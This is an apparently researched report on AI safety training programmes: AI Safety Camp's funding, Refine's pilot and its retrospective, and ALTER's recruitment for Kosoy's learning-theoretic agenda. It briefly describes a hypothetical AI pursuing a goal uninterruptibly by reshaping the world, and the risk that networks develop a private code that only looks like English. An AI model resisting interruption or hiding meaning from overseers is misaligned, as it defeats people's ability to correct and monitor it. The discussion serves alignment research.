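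Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition, from January to April 2024, as volunteers. It was the largest so far, with 130 participants in 26 projects. They had $99,000 from SFF that they could spend only on stipends, so they could pay participants but not themselves.

AI Safety Camp's plans for a tenth edition included a minimal version costing $58,000, almost all of it salaries for two organisers over four months. The organisers would get the teams started and then leave them to work on their own. A normal version would cost $313,000, which would pay three organisers for six months and include $185,000 for stipends, at $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. The camp had already shown that it could run without stipends, and one former participant argued that it should drop them and save the money for organisers.

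On 24 January 2024, during the camp's ninth edition, Remmelt and Linsefors warned that it might be the last. They had used up their savings and would not organise another without funding. An appeal launched a month earlier had raised €5,000 from one donor and $7,000 from five others through the crowdfunding site Manifund. Manifund would return the $7,000 unless the total on its site reached $28,000. Remmelt and Linsefors also quoted an early estimate that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. The estimate came from Arb Research, which they had paid to assess the camp.

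After donors came forward, the organisers announced on 29 April 2024, three months after *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* appeared, that a tenth edition would take place, though they had only just enough money for the budget version.

### Why funders declined, and what alumni replied

Kwa asked in January 2024 whether funders might have had a good reason to turn the camp down. Kwa thought the camp probably no longer attracted the strongest applicants, because MATS had become more prestigious. Only two of the papers the camp listed as its own dated from after 2021, and neither had appeared at a top conference. Kwa also worried about Ellen's judgement, because Ellen kept sharing essays that Kwa was 90 per cent sure were "obvious crankery". The essays were by Forrest Landry, who argues that advanced AI can never be kept under control.

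Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had assessed the camp for the LTFF, gave a more specific reason. Habryka had looked at the research leads and teams for what was probably the 2023 edition and was unexcited by almost all of them. The leads seemed markedly weaker than in earlier years. Habryka still thought well of the LTFF's past grants to the camp, but did not think a good record up to 2021 was much evidence about a programme whose projects had different leads. The LTFF could have funded only the promising teams, but there were too few of them, and Habryka recommended against a grant.

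In their appeal, the organisers pointed out that the same person had evaluated the camp for both the LTFF and SFF in the latest round. Because the field has so few funders, one sceptical evaluator could block two of the main sources of money. Open Philanthropy had also turned the camp down. Ellen said that Open Philanthropy's programmes did not fit the camp, that the camp had sent it only a brief application in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, and that his public criticism of the funder had probably not helped. The head of the Open Philanthropy team responsible later wrote that the organisers' part in protests against AI companies had not affected the decision.

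Linsefors replied to Kwa that the camp was not trying to be MATS, and that anyone who thought only MATS-style programmes were worth running must believe both that only the very best people matter and that MATS never turns any of them away. Linsefors suspected that the first belief was wrong and called the second "kind of insane", since some camp participants later got into MATS. Linsefors also argued that most of the camp's value lay in what people learned and went on to do elsewhere, rather than in the papers. One participant in the previous edition regretted joining, which Linsefors took seriously, but Linsefors regularly met others who had found the camp very useful.

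Several of those others wrote in. Lucius Bushnaq, who donated the €5,000, took part in 2022 and was still working on a continuation of that year's project at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Bushnaq thought there was a good chance of never having entered the field without the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, a participant in 2021–22, got more out of MATS but guessed that the camp was about fifty times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which at the camp was between $600 and $3,000. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, found the camp somewhat useful as a start.

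Bushnaq noted that the camp's list had only eight papers. There were six in the camp's first four years and two in the next two, a fall from 1.5 a year to one. Such small numbers are weak evidence of a decline, although the camp was also growing during that time.

The alumni are less persuasive as an answer to Habryka, whose complaint was about the research leads, because all three had attended by spring 2022, before the camp came to rely on leads. Bushnaq glanced at the ninth edition's projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those that established mentors had proposed in 2022. Bushnaq and Habryka were both giving quick impressions. Bushnaq admired the camp, and Habryka was judging plans and people before any research had taken place. Kolb's move from team member to lead is some evidence in the camp's favour, but it is one case among dozens of projects.

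Linsefors responded to the worries about Ellen by explaining how the two divided the work. Ellen believes that advanced AI cannot be made safe and accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict it. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible, accepted most of the projects, and welcomed Ellen's too because any delay would leave more time for research. Barnett was not fully reassured. Three of the four projects in Ellen's part of the programme seemed to be about advocacy, and Barnett feared that newcomers would not realise how unusual its views were, and that clumsy campaigning would make the whole field look careless. Barnett still thought the camp was likely to be good on balance. Ellen replied that he had kept each project within narrow limits, but conceded that he should not have shared some of the essays while they were so unpolished. He also noted that SFF had given Landry $170,000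 and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument.

The subject came up again more sharply a year later. Habryka thought campaigning to stop AI was quite reasonable in itself, but now said Ellen's conduct in arguments was the main reason for not supporting the camp. Habryka also reported hearing several people hesitate to apply because of Ellen. Linsefors said that Ellen had so far accepted no project that Linsefors would have rejected, and that project leads worked with very little involvement from the organisers. Bushnaq also thought Ellen's technical argument was wrong, but still thought the recent camps were good.

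Replacing Ellen would not be simple, because other organisers had come and gone while he stayed and did nearly all the fundraising. Linsefors guessed that without one person committed for the long term, the camp would have about a fifty per cent chance of closing each year.

### The eleventh and twelfth editions

That second argument took place under the organisers' next appeal, published in January 2025 and titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'". Linsefors was about to take a break from organising. Robert Kralisch, who had led a conceptual project in 2023, would look after the technical and conceptual projects, and Ellen those on stopping or pausing AI. They asked for at least $15,000, which would keep them both available to support about ten projects informally. With $40,000 they could run a full edition of 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could pay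 a third organiser and take on 35. Stipends for everyone would bring the total to $300,000. Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* put the cost of stipends at $230,000. Shortly before its deadline of 1 February, the appeal had raised about $6,000. The eleventh edition nevertheless went ahead in January 2026.

By then the organisers were raising money for the twelfth edition. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for up to $126,000 for salaries and basic costs, and up to $180,000 in total so that the organisers could plan further ahead and perhaps hire someone. SFF had agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026. In late January, with 41 days to go, the Manifund appeal had raised none of its $20,000 minimum.

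On a separate donation page, AI Safety Camp showed $20,000 raised towards the $110,000 that SFF was prepared to match. Another copy of the appeal lists $50,000 of the match as unused, which would mean that donors had given about $60,000. SFF's match would bring that to about $120,000, close to the $126,000 for basic costs.

It is unclear whether the organisers raised the rest or whether the twelfth edition is going ahead. According to a notice beside *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* on the EA Forum, the LTFF's managers have decided to step down and close the fund, so the organisers can no longer count on it to reverse its decision.

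## Refine: an incubator for new research agendas

Adam Shimi, who had entered the field with informal help from Evan Hubinger, set up a research incubator called Refine in 2022. The LTFF funded Refine, and its host was Conjecture, a for-profit alignment start-up that three people had founded in London in late 2021. Refine ran once, from August to October that year, with five participants.

### The case for more approaches

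Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which Shimi wrote shortly before the cohort began, gives his reasoning. He didn't think any existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution. He expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", ideas that are wrong in a way that teaches something, and he wanted many more people making different ones. He also drew on the history of science, particularly Hasok Chang's work on electrolysis and chemical atomism. He argued that discoveries in confusing fields tend to come from many partial views of a problem, which someone may later combine, and seldom from one genius who understands the whole problem. Like Altair's comparison with Turing, this argument leaves out the ideas that came to nothing.

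Shimi blamed the shortage of different approaches on how people entered the field. Nearly every route involved a mentor who already had an agenda, and newcomers also learned the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is. Shimi called these assumptions "ontological commitments" and thought they made it hard to explore a very different approach afterwards. For this reason, he described SERI MATS as an "accelerated PhD", and he applied the same label to the most recent AI Safety Camp, in which he had taken part.

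Others never started because they overestimated how much mathematics they needed and believed they first had to read all the earlier literature or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought the field was broad but shallow, so a few key ideas mattered more than complete coverage. Those who did start alone got very little feedback, even on the Alignment Forum.

Participants in Refine worked on "research bets", which Shimi defined as ideas promising enough to try out for a few months to see whether they have more potential. A bet has to meet a much lower bar than a research agenda. By the end of the programme, each participant was supposed to have chosen one bet that they could investigate for another six months and that a funder might reasonably support.

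### Selection and the twelve weeks

Shimi advertised a full-time fellowship that covered travel and housing and paid a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. At that rate, stipends for five people over three months come to about $45,000. Participants had no obligation to work on Conjecture's research or collaborate with it later. For administrative reasons the programme began in France and then moved to Conjecture's London offices.

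Shimi most wanted applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good start-up founders. By this he meant people who keep working on a question when they are confused and try another approach when one fails. His second criterion was access to unusual ideas, which he illustrated by retelling a story about a juggler who took his best moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine, and whom other jugglers could copy only badly. He gave the least weight to an understanding of alignment, since he assumed that anyone who bothered to apply had the minimum. He thought that knowing the field well could even hurt, by narrowing what seemed sensible to try.

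He chose Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Gietelink Oldenziel and Linsefors had been MIRI summer fellows in 2018, and Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp the same year.

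Before arriving, the participants read five posts by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, which take very different views of alignment. They spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science. One topic was the contrast between research that resembles a mosaic, in which each finding adds a piece, and a palimpsest, a manuscript that people scrape clean and write over. The second week was about how anyone can know things about alignment.

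The other ten weeks followed a loop. A participant came up with an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its assumptions, its failings and anything interesting about how it was wrong. They decided whether the idea was open or closed. If it was open, the participant went on to the questions the discussion had raised. They might close an idea because it was irrelevant, because something else mattered more, or because neither of them saw how to improve it. The participant wrote up the closed idea and started on another.

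Shimi was the only regular mentor. He called himself a generalist, meaning someone who could find value and faults in almost any approach without steering people towards his own topic. Relying on him also saved the time of the field's few senior researchers. Five of them (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and Wentworth) agreed only to look at the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them.

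He also tried to avoid judging participants during the programme. He wrote that constant evaluation wears people down, especially those whose work may produce no results for years. He planned to assess participants when selecting them and in the post-mortem, and only try to help them in between. At MIRI's AIRCS workshops, by contrast, Arthur had been both a guest and a job candidate.

### Unbounded atomic optimization

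Two of Shimi's own ideas took up much of the teaching. He introduced the first, "unbounded atomic optimization", in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) to find what rival accounts of AI risk have in common. "Optimization" here means pushing the world into some set of states. It is "unbounded" if there is no known limit to how much will occur, and "atomic" if people cannot in practice interrupt it. The term "atomic" comes from distributed computing, where other processes can never observe an atomic operation half-finished.

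His example starts with a modest goal, to produce 20 billion paper clips a year in the United States, about twice the output at the time. A system could reach that goal by building some factories. But if it must also make sure that it reaches the goal and does not slip back, any additional effort goes into reliability, and there is always another risk to remove, such as a steel shortage or people who might interfere. With enough effort available, the most reliable way to meet the goal is to rearrange the Earth around paper-clip production. A weak system would run out of means long before that, and people could stop a strong but interruptible one when they noticed what it was doing. The disaster therefore requires a powerful system that people cannot interrupt, as well as a badly chosen goal.

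The scenarios in the literature differ mostly in what makes the process impossible to interrupt. In the oldest, an AI improves itself too fast for anyone to react. In those of Christiano, Hubinger and Critch, people have time, but stopping would require the whole world to coordinate. Shimi had grown tired of critics who dismissed AI risk because they found the oldest scenario implausible. The general claim is at least as probable as any one scenario that falls under it, so refuting one scenario does not refute the claim. This does not show that the claim's probability is high.

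One reader found the concept useful but told Shimi to replace "atomic" with "uninterruptible", since "atomic" only made people ask what it meant. Another objected to his description of MIRI's early work as assuming a hand-written program that improves itself. This reader said that agent foundations assumes nothing about how people will build the first powerful systems. Shimi still suspected that the idea of such a program had influenced which questions MIRI asked, but said he might be wrong.

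Shimi also acknowledged that the abstraction assumes alignment is difficult and was coloured by his own views. He thought it was wishful thinking that each generation of AI might be only slightly stronger than the last, leaving people able to stop and correct it, much as cathedral builders could watch cracks develop over decades. A newcomer who spent the first fortnight on his framing was therefore absorbing the kind of commitment that Refine was meant to avoid, although a much broader one than a mentor's research agenda.

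### Epistemological vigilance

The second idea is a habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind a method. Shimi took the name from the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who got it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. In one of Shimi's examples, a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories chosen in advance, then treats the result as evidence that the categories are real, even though the children had no other way to answer.

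Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* applies the habit to six assumptions that scientists and engineers can normally make without serious consequences. One is that a problem allows second attempts. During the Apollo programme, engines blew up and metal sheets warped in tests that simulated the temperatures of space, and the engineers kept repairing and retesting everything until it stopped breaking. If a very powerful AI system fails badly, there may be nobody left to repair it. Another assumption is that researchers can examine what they study. In 2022 they could not examine an AI able to reshape the world, because none existed, so some people proposed waiting until one did. Shimi replied that this plan requires surviving the first failures, so anyone who rejects the assumption about second attempts must also reject the plan.

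The remaining four work in a similar way. A bridge designer knows roughly the largest load the bridge will carry, but nobody has a comparable limit for a future AI. Forecasters often extrapolate from what is likely now, but strong optimization makes unlikely outcomes likely. Scientists isolate a phenomenon to study it, but attackers have broken secure computer systems by measuring the power a chip draws, which the designers' models left out. And an intervention may not have a simple effect. For example, when a drug blocks some of a cancer's signalling pathways, the tumour can adapt by using the others.

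Conjecture's position was that all six assumptions fail by default, but Shimi let his readers argue that an assumption holds, as long as they did not rely on it without noticing. This makes the list a useful set of questions for beginners to ask about an idea, even if they disagree with Shimi about AI.

### The blog-post days

Refine also set days for everyone to publish something. The first, on 12 August 2022, produced posts including Gietelink Oldenziel's "All the posts I will never write". The second came after the first week of work on the participants' own ideas. According to Shimi in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, it produced fewer posts, but those who published nothing had found interesting research to do or read while trying. The third stretched over most of a week and produced four posts. *Refine’s Third Blog Post Day/Week* reports that the fifth participant was trying out a research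 support role. By then Shimi cared more about how many ideas people tried than about how clearly they wrote them up, and planned to work on clarity in October.

One of the four was Bricman's "Representational Tethers". A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which need not correspond to any human concept. Bricman wanted to tie these to human representations, to make translation between the two possible and to keep the network's concepts from drifting too far from human ones. Suppose one program describes a network's internal state in ordinary words, and another rebuilds the state from those words alone. Anything missing from the rebuilt state is something the words did not capture. Training could then favour states that can be rebuilt accurately, so that people overseeing the network could read descriptions of them. However, the two programs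 might develop a private code that only looks like English. The proposal is specific enough to try, but it belongs to an established line of work on making neural networks understandable.

Chin wrote as someone still learning the subject. AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* lists four of Chin's posts, including a review of a course on machine-learning safety, a newcomer's guide to the field, and "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". In "What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem", Chin argued for building safety into machine-learning models during development. This is standard practice in engineering, where designers usually know what loads to expect and have earlier failures to learn from. Shimi's list includes both of these assumptions, and Chin's proposal depends on there being good reasons to keep them.

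### The result: none out of five

Shimi published his assessment in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* on 24 November 2022. Refine had aimed to create conceptual researchers comparable to Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger or Byrnes, with their own, radically different agendas. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Another was still building a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment. Shimi wrote that, measured against the target alone, the score was 0 out of 5 and the pilot had failed.

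Shimi was happier with the rest. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, roughly five each, and some of them excited him. The participants had also become more productive and met many researchers. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had helped them more than what they would have done otherwise. Shimi expected most, and perhaps all, of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

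The survey is weak evidence, since people who have just spent three paid months with an organiser are likely to answer kindly. The outside opinions are also hard to use. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, but some participants had already been working in the field when they arrived, so their understanding may not have come from the programme. Other researchers were negative. Shimi gave the praise more weight because the field is generally so critical, but he did not report how many researchers gave each opinion.

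The score is harsh for one small cohort after three months. One commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi rated it more highly than he did. The commenter thought that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, and that success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. When a reader of the retrospective asked whether SERI MATS or similar programmes had figures to compare with the score, Shimi knew of none.

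### What Shimi would have changed

Shimi concluded that he had not done enough at any stage to reach the target. He had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers belonging to effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities from which most alignment researchers already came, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. PIBBSS had recruited a more varied group, but it too had trouble recruiting from fields as distant from alignment as the social sciences.

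Selection should also have been stricter about four traits. Anyone who will work independently straight after the programme has to want to do conceptual alignment research right away, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

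The teaching had consisted mostly of discussing Shimi's two ideas and giving feedback. He now wanted explicit exercises, such as mapping out the steps from a piece of research to a possible solution. He also wanted participants to start by finding as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, and to get a broad tour of current research. They had come to understand the problem deeply only towards the end, and until then he had spent much of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

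The tour of current research partly reverses the original design. In July, Shimi had worried that newcomers learned too much from established researchers. By November, he thought the newcomers would have had better ideas if they had learned more about others' work earlier. He might have reconciled the two views by teaching many agendas briefly, but he did not get to try this.

Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new research directions, because it left the central question of what solving alignment requires to the trainees. He thought this could be right if there were decades to spare, or if the organiser had no ideas of his own. But he believed he had a plan, and that looking for the answer was the job of the epistemology team he led at Conjecture.

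### Why there was no second cohort

Shimi gave three reasons for not running Refine again. Aiming properly at the target would take more effort than he had put in. SERI MATS was already doing a great job of increasing the amount of conceptual research, and seemed open to adopting some of Refine's ideas. He also considered his epistemology team's work more fundamental and more neglected than field-building, and thought he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone else he knew who did it.

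A reader questioned the second reason, pointing out that SERI MATS matched each participant with one mentor, did not particularly encourage new agendas, and recruited from the same communities as Refine. Shimi himself had made the first two criticisms four months earlier. He explained under the retrospective for Conjecture that he had since given the MATS organisers his thoughts about productive mistakes and some reading in the history of science. When he first conceived Refine, people outside America had no programme of this kind that they could attend in person, and none anywhere spent much time on conceptual work. He thought that MATS and PIBBSS were by then fixing both problems. The only thing he did not expect MATS to take over was the search for people with very different backgrounds, which he hoped PIBBSS might manage. MATS went on to have mainly empirical mentors, as 80,000 Hours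 notes, so the second reason looks weaker now than in 2022.

Money is not among the reasons given, although the retrospective came out thirteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The third reason was probably decisive, because Refine's only organiser was also its only regular mentor, and he wanted to do something else.

### The five participants by 2026

Leake came closest to the original target. In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake announced a European non-profit of the same name to work on agent foundations. The plan was to write down, in mathematics, a goal that would lead to a good world if a powerful AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it.

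Leake's main candidate for the goal was the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. In this scheme, a researcher receives a question in a computer file and, after a week of thought, saves an answer in another file. The goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. This gives a function from questions to considered human answers, and the AI's goal is whatever those answers would specify, so nobody has to write down human values directly. The scheme requires a mathematical description that picks out two particular files from a universe, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a separate heading for this "blob location problem". The same page connects QACI with Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

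Leake expected significant progress within months to years, said that several researchers intended to join full-time, and hoped to run a fellowship. The 2025 count of the field's staff listed Orthogonal as active, with one person. Orthogonal's research agenda is Leake's own, which is what Refine was trying to produce. It is debatable whether the agenda is radically different, since Leake largely shared MIRI's view of the risk and placed the work within agent foundations.

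Gietelink Oldenziel mostly built organisations for other theorists. In 2023 he joined the core team of Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn from data, to study how neural networks develop during training. He was responsible for strategy and outreach while studying for a doctorate at University College London. He and Ammann then announced a conference on theoretical alignment in *Announcing ILIAD* (2024). Since then he has announced, alone or with others, two more ILIAD conferences, agent-foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University and a journal for alignment research.

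A bibliography page, *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel*, lists two of his papers. One, on how language-model-style networks represent their beliefs internally, appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In February 2026, Iliad, an organisation whose programmes he has helped to announce, opened applications for a three-month fellowship. Iliad's *Announcement* describes the fellowship as mentored research, the format to which Refine was meant to be an alternative.

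Linsefors went back to running AI Safety Camp. Bricman and Chin clearly documented their work at Refine in their posts, but neither Shimi's retrospective nor the forum's list covers their later work.

By the stated target, Refine's count therefore rises from zero to one at most, and only if QACI counts as a new approach. Shimi's looser prediction has held up better, because at least three of the five participants went on to do substantial work in the field. It is less clear how much Refine contributed to that, since Linsefors and Gietelink Oldenziel had both been active in the field for years before it. Refine is most likely to have made a real difference for Leake, who went from the incubator to an independent agenda within about a year, but Shimi had chosen all five partly because they seemed likely to develop independent agendas anyway.

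## ALTER and CORAL: support for one mathematical agenda

In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy was looking for people to join her learning-theoretic research agenda, whereas Shimi wanted people who would start their own. Kosoy had written up her agenda in 2018. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the write-up the $7,500 first prize in a contest for alignment research, chiefly because she explained why she had chosen her problems.

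The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a new Israeli charity directed by David Manheim, set out to find colleagues for Kosoy, who sits on its board. ALTER works mainly on AI policy. Manheim helps write international standards, for example on what counts as human oversight of an AI system. The charity has also worked on biosecurity and campaigned for Israel to add iodine to table salt. It hired a mathematician and offered a prize to support Kosoy's agenda, and later employed Kosoy and handled much of her team's administration.

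ALTER's 2022 conference contributed less to the agenda. It took place at the Technion, the university in Haifa where Kosoy is now a doctoral student, and its speakers included Stuart Russell. ALTER found its first AI safety fellow, Ram Rachum, at the conference, but he studied cooperation and deception among AI agents rather than Kosoy's mathematics.

### What a recruit has to learn

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn something. Kosoy wants to extend it until researchers can prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo explains that mathematics is appealing here because it requires precise definitions. Anyone can join a conversation about whether an AI has "goals" or "understanding", but without such definitions a disagreement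 comes down to conflicting intuitions.

Many proofs in learning theory assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This is plausible if the learner is more complex than its environment, but not if the environment includes other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game without knowing each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, so if Bob plays it, Alice's assumption is false. This is called the grain-of-truth problem, and it resembles Emmy's problem in "Embedded Agency", where she lives inside the world she is trying to understand.

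Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It allows a hypothesis to leave part of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis about driving might describe the road exactly but assume only that other drivers obey the law. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a credal set, a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so in ordinary cases it has a worst member.

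The agent then judges each policy (a complete plan for how to act) by the worst distribution in the set. If C is the credal set and U is utility, the infra-Bayesian rule is:

choose the policy π with the highest value of min over P in C of E[U], where P and π together determine the expectation

Suppose there are two possible environments. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0.4 in both. The credal set contains every probability p, from 0 to 1, of being in the first environment. A's expected reward is p, so its worst case is 0. B's is always 0.4, so an agent following the rule chooses B. An ordinary Bayesian who thought the two environments equally likely would expect 0.5 from A and choose it instead.

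The choice depends on how much the hypothesis leaves open. If it put p at 0.6 or above, A's worst case would be 0.6 and the infra-Bayesian agent would choose A as well. The rule also applies to whole policies, which can involve chance. Add an action C that pays 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. It is as bad as A in the worst case, but an agent that tosses a coin between A and C expects 0.5 in either environment, which is better than B. (This works only if the environment cannot change after the coin has landed.)

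One worry is that such an agent will be too cautious to act. If its credal set includes an environment in which every action earns a reward of 0, and rewards are never negative, then every policy has a worst-case reward of 0 and the rule ranks them all equally. So the hypotheses must be informative enough to rule out such environments, and the agent needs a way to learn which hypothesis is true.

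Learning theorists measure success at this by regret. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what happens. Let V* be the payoff per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. After T rounds:

regret = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward

A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some function of T, whichever hypothesis is true. If regret stays below √T, it is less than 10 after 100 rounds and less than 100 after 10,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

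In the first example, suppose the learner has two hypotheses. One leaves p completely open in each round, and the other puts it at 0.7 or above. If the second is true, V* is 0.7, and a learner that always plays B is 300 behind after 1,000 rounds, so the learner has to try A. But if the first is true, A might pay 1 for a hundred rounds and 0 from then on. A learner that never returned to B would then finish with 100, when B would have given it 400. A good learner therefore has to keep checking A's payoffs as it plays.

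If p is completely open and A happens to pay 1 in every round, a learner that earns 0.4 a round still has no regret, because no learner could have guaranteed more. As Kosoy and Pathak note, this benchmark is easier to meet than one based on whatever would have been best in hindsight. That is why bounds are possible in settings where learning theorists have found the usual standard unattainable.

All this is only the starting point for the agenda. A recruit must also be able to prove regret bounds and know enough complexity theory to tell whether a computer could carry out the method in practice. They must then learn definitions that appear only in Kosoy's and Appel's writings. The first people Kosoy tried to recruit had neither the reading list she published in 2023 nor the video lectures she published in 2024.

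### One hire and one prize entry

In April 2022 ALTER advertised for a mathematician to work with Kosoy, using a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. The job was remote and open to people in most countries. Kosoy's advertisement required a research record that included proving original theorems. ALTER hired Vadim Weinstein, and at the end of that year it was excited about the potential of the hire. FTX had collapsed by then, so the position needed another funder.

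By mid-2023 ALTER had reported that this first hire "was not as successful as hoped". It did not say what had gone wrong, but it proposed that Kosoy give the next person more guidance and that ALTER hire people only once it understood what they concretely planned to do. It also wanted a research manager but had no money for one. A good mathematician new to this agenda evidently needs a supervisor's time, and the only supervisor available was Kosoy, whom the hire was meant to help.

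ALTER had meanwhile tried a prize, which needed almost no supervision. In September 2022 it offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023. Contestants could choose from eight topics, including the grain-of-truth problem and learning in environments with traps, where a single mistake is irreversible and ordinary trial and error doesn't work. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". Kosoy's examples of a sufficient contribution included the central definition of her own "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" and the theorems about it.

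Kosoy would choose three finalists, and judges would then score each from 0 to 4. To win, an entry needed at least 12 of a possible 16 points, an average of three per judge. Anyone whom ALTER employed or supported was ineligible, as were its board members and the judges' close relatives. Kosoy said her main reason for offering the prize was to hire the winners. ALTER promised contestants no mentorship and regarded this as an advantage, since the prize would find people who could work with little guidance. Contestants could still send in research proposals for comment and ask technical questions on the MIRIx groups' Discord server.

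There was exactly one entry, and it was not good enough to win.

The 2018 contest that Kosoy won offered $10,000 in total and drew entries from twelve people in eleven weeks. ALTER offered five times as much and allowed a year, but it required a publishable advance in a theory that hardly anyone outside Kosoy's circle had studied. A mathematician able to win would have had to spend months learning the theory without pay, with no guarantee of winning. The prize could reward people already working on the agenda, but most of them were ineligible.

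According to ALTER, "well over 100" people had filled in a form by early 2024 to say they were interested in mathematical alignment, and ALTER began to put them in touch with one another. The form takes only a few minutes to fill in, so the number is weak evidence of how many of them could do the mathematics. ALTER has since started an annual prize with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence, but this prize is for any AI safety research done in Israel.

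### Scholars at MATS, and two programmes that never ran

MATS selected and paid the scholars and Kosoy supplied the problems, so she could train people without running a programme herself. She mentored in the winter 2022 cohort, and by October 2023 one scholar from that cohort had a long-term position working on the agenda. This was probably Gergely Szucs, whom an American sister project of ALTER had hired by early 2024. Kosoy thought the cohort's most impressive work was a piece that was still unpublished.

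She mentored again the following winter, but joined too late to be named in the original announcement. ALTER (2024) mentions two results from her scholars, one on the running time of "string machines", a model of computation from the agenda, and the other on haggling between infra-Bayesian agents. Both were small pieces of theory that someone working on the agenda could use. Kosoy mentored at PIBBSS in 2025 and 2026. For 2026 she said that exceptional fellows might go on to a paid fellowship at CORAL if there was funding.

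Kosoy also planned two programmes of her own. The first was an internship that would have had people move to Israel temporarily. ALTER listed it among its tentative plans in mid-2023, together with academic workshops, but Kosoy never formally announced it. After the war began that October, she postponed it indefinitely and told prospective applicants to try her track at MATS instead.

The second got further. On 16 February 2025 Kosoy asked for expressions of interest in a summer mentorship programme for two to four people. She was looking mainly for doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics or computer science who had already proved original theorems, though she did not insist on formal credentials. Applicants would take a test of several mathematical problems in April and hear the result in early May. From the end of May to the end of August, participants would receive a stipend and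 have a weekly video call with Kosoy. The work would be online except for a two-week workshop in June, in Israel or Europe, with travel and lodging paid.

Participants were to choose from a list of projects that Kosoy had prepared. A typical project asked the participant to take a sketched idea from the agenda and write it up rigorously for the Alignment Forum, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. Refine had expected participants to find their own questions, but Kosoy supplied them because she believed that the agenda was the best remaining chance of solving the technical problem and that it had many questions ready for people to work on in parallel. Participants who shared that belief would lose nothing by starting from her list, while the rest would finish with a good deal of learning theory and one exposition of someone else's idea.

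The test and the small intake were sensible responses to the problems of the earlier schemes. Kosoy would have known beforehand whether participants could do the mathematics, and they would have had the guidance that ALTER thought its first hire had lacked. But she could not raise the money, so the programme did not take place. She sent interested people to PIBBSS.

Kosoy did not publish a budget. At Refine's rate of about $3,000 a month, stipends for four people over three months would have cost $36,000, and the workshop perhaps as much again. The total would have been small compared with what funders were already paying for research on the same agenda.

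### Who paid for the research

ALTER put what remained of its FTX grant in a separate account until the legal position was clear. At the end of 2022, it reported that its Israeli bank had stopped it from receiving money from any international organisation because it had once taken a grant from FTX. For a time, ALTER could not collect the other grants it had won. It eventually reached a settlement with the FTX estate and returned the money it had not spent or committed. It did not have to repay the rest, which was about a third of the grant.

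Funding to replace Kosoy's researcher came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Lightspeed Grants then gave $316,900 for learning theory and mathematical alignment, and SFF added $23,000. ALTER had to decide how to divide the combined $339,900 between projects.

Some of the work moved to the United States, where a new project, separate from ALTER, hired researchers. Its sponsor was Ashgro, which receives grants for projects that are not themselves charities. The project hired Szucs first and Appel in 2024, when MIRI was giving up mathematical research.

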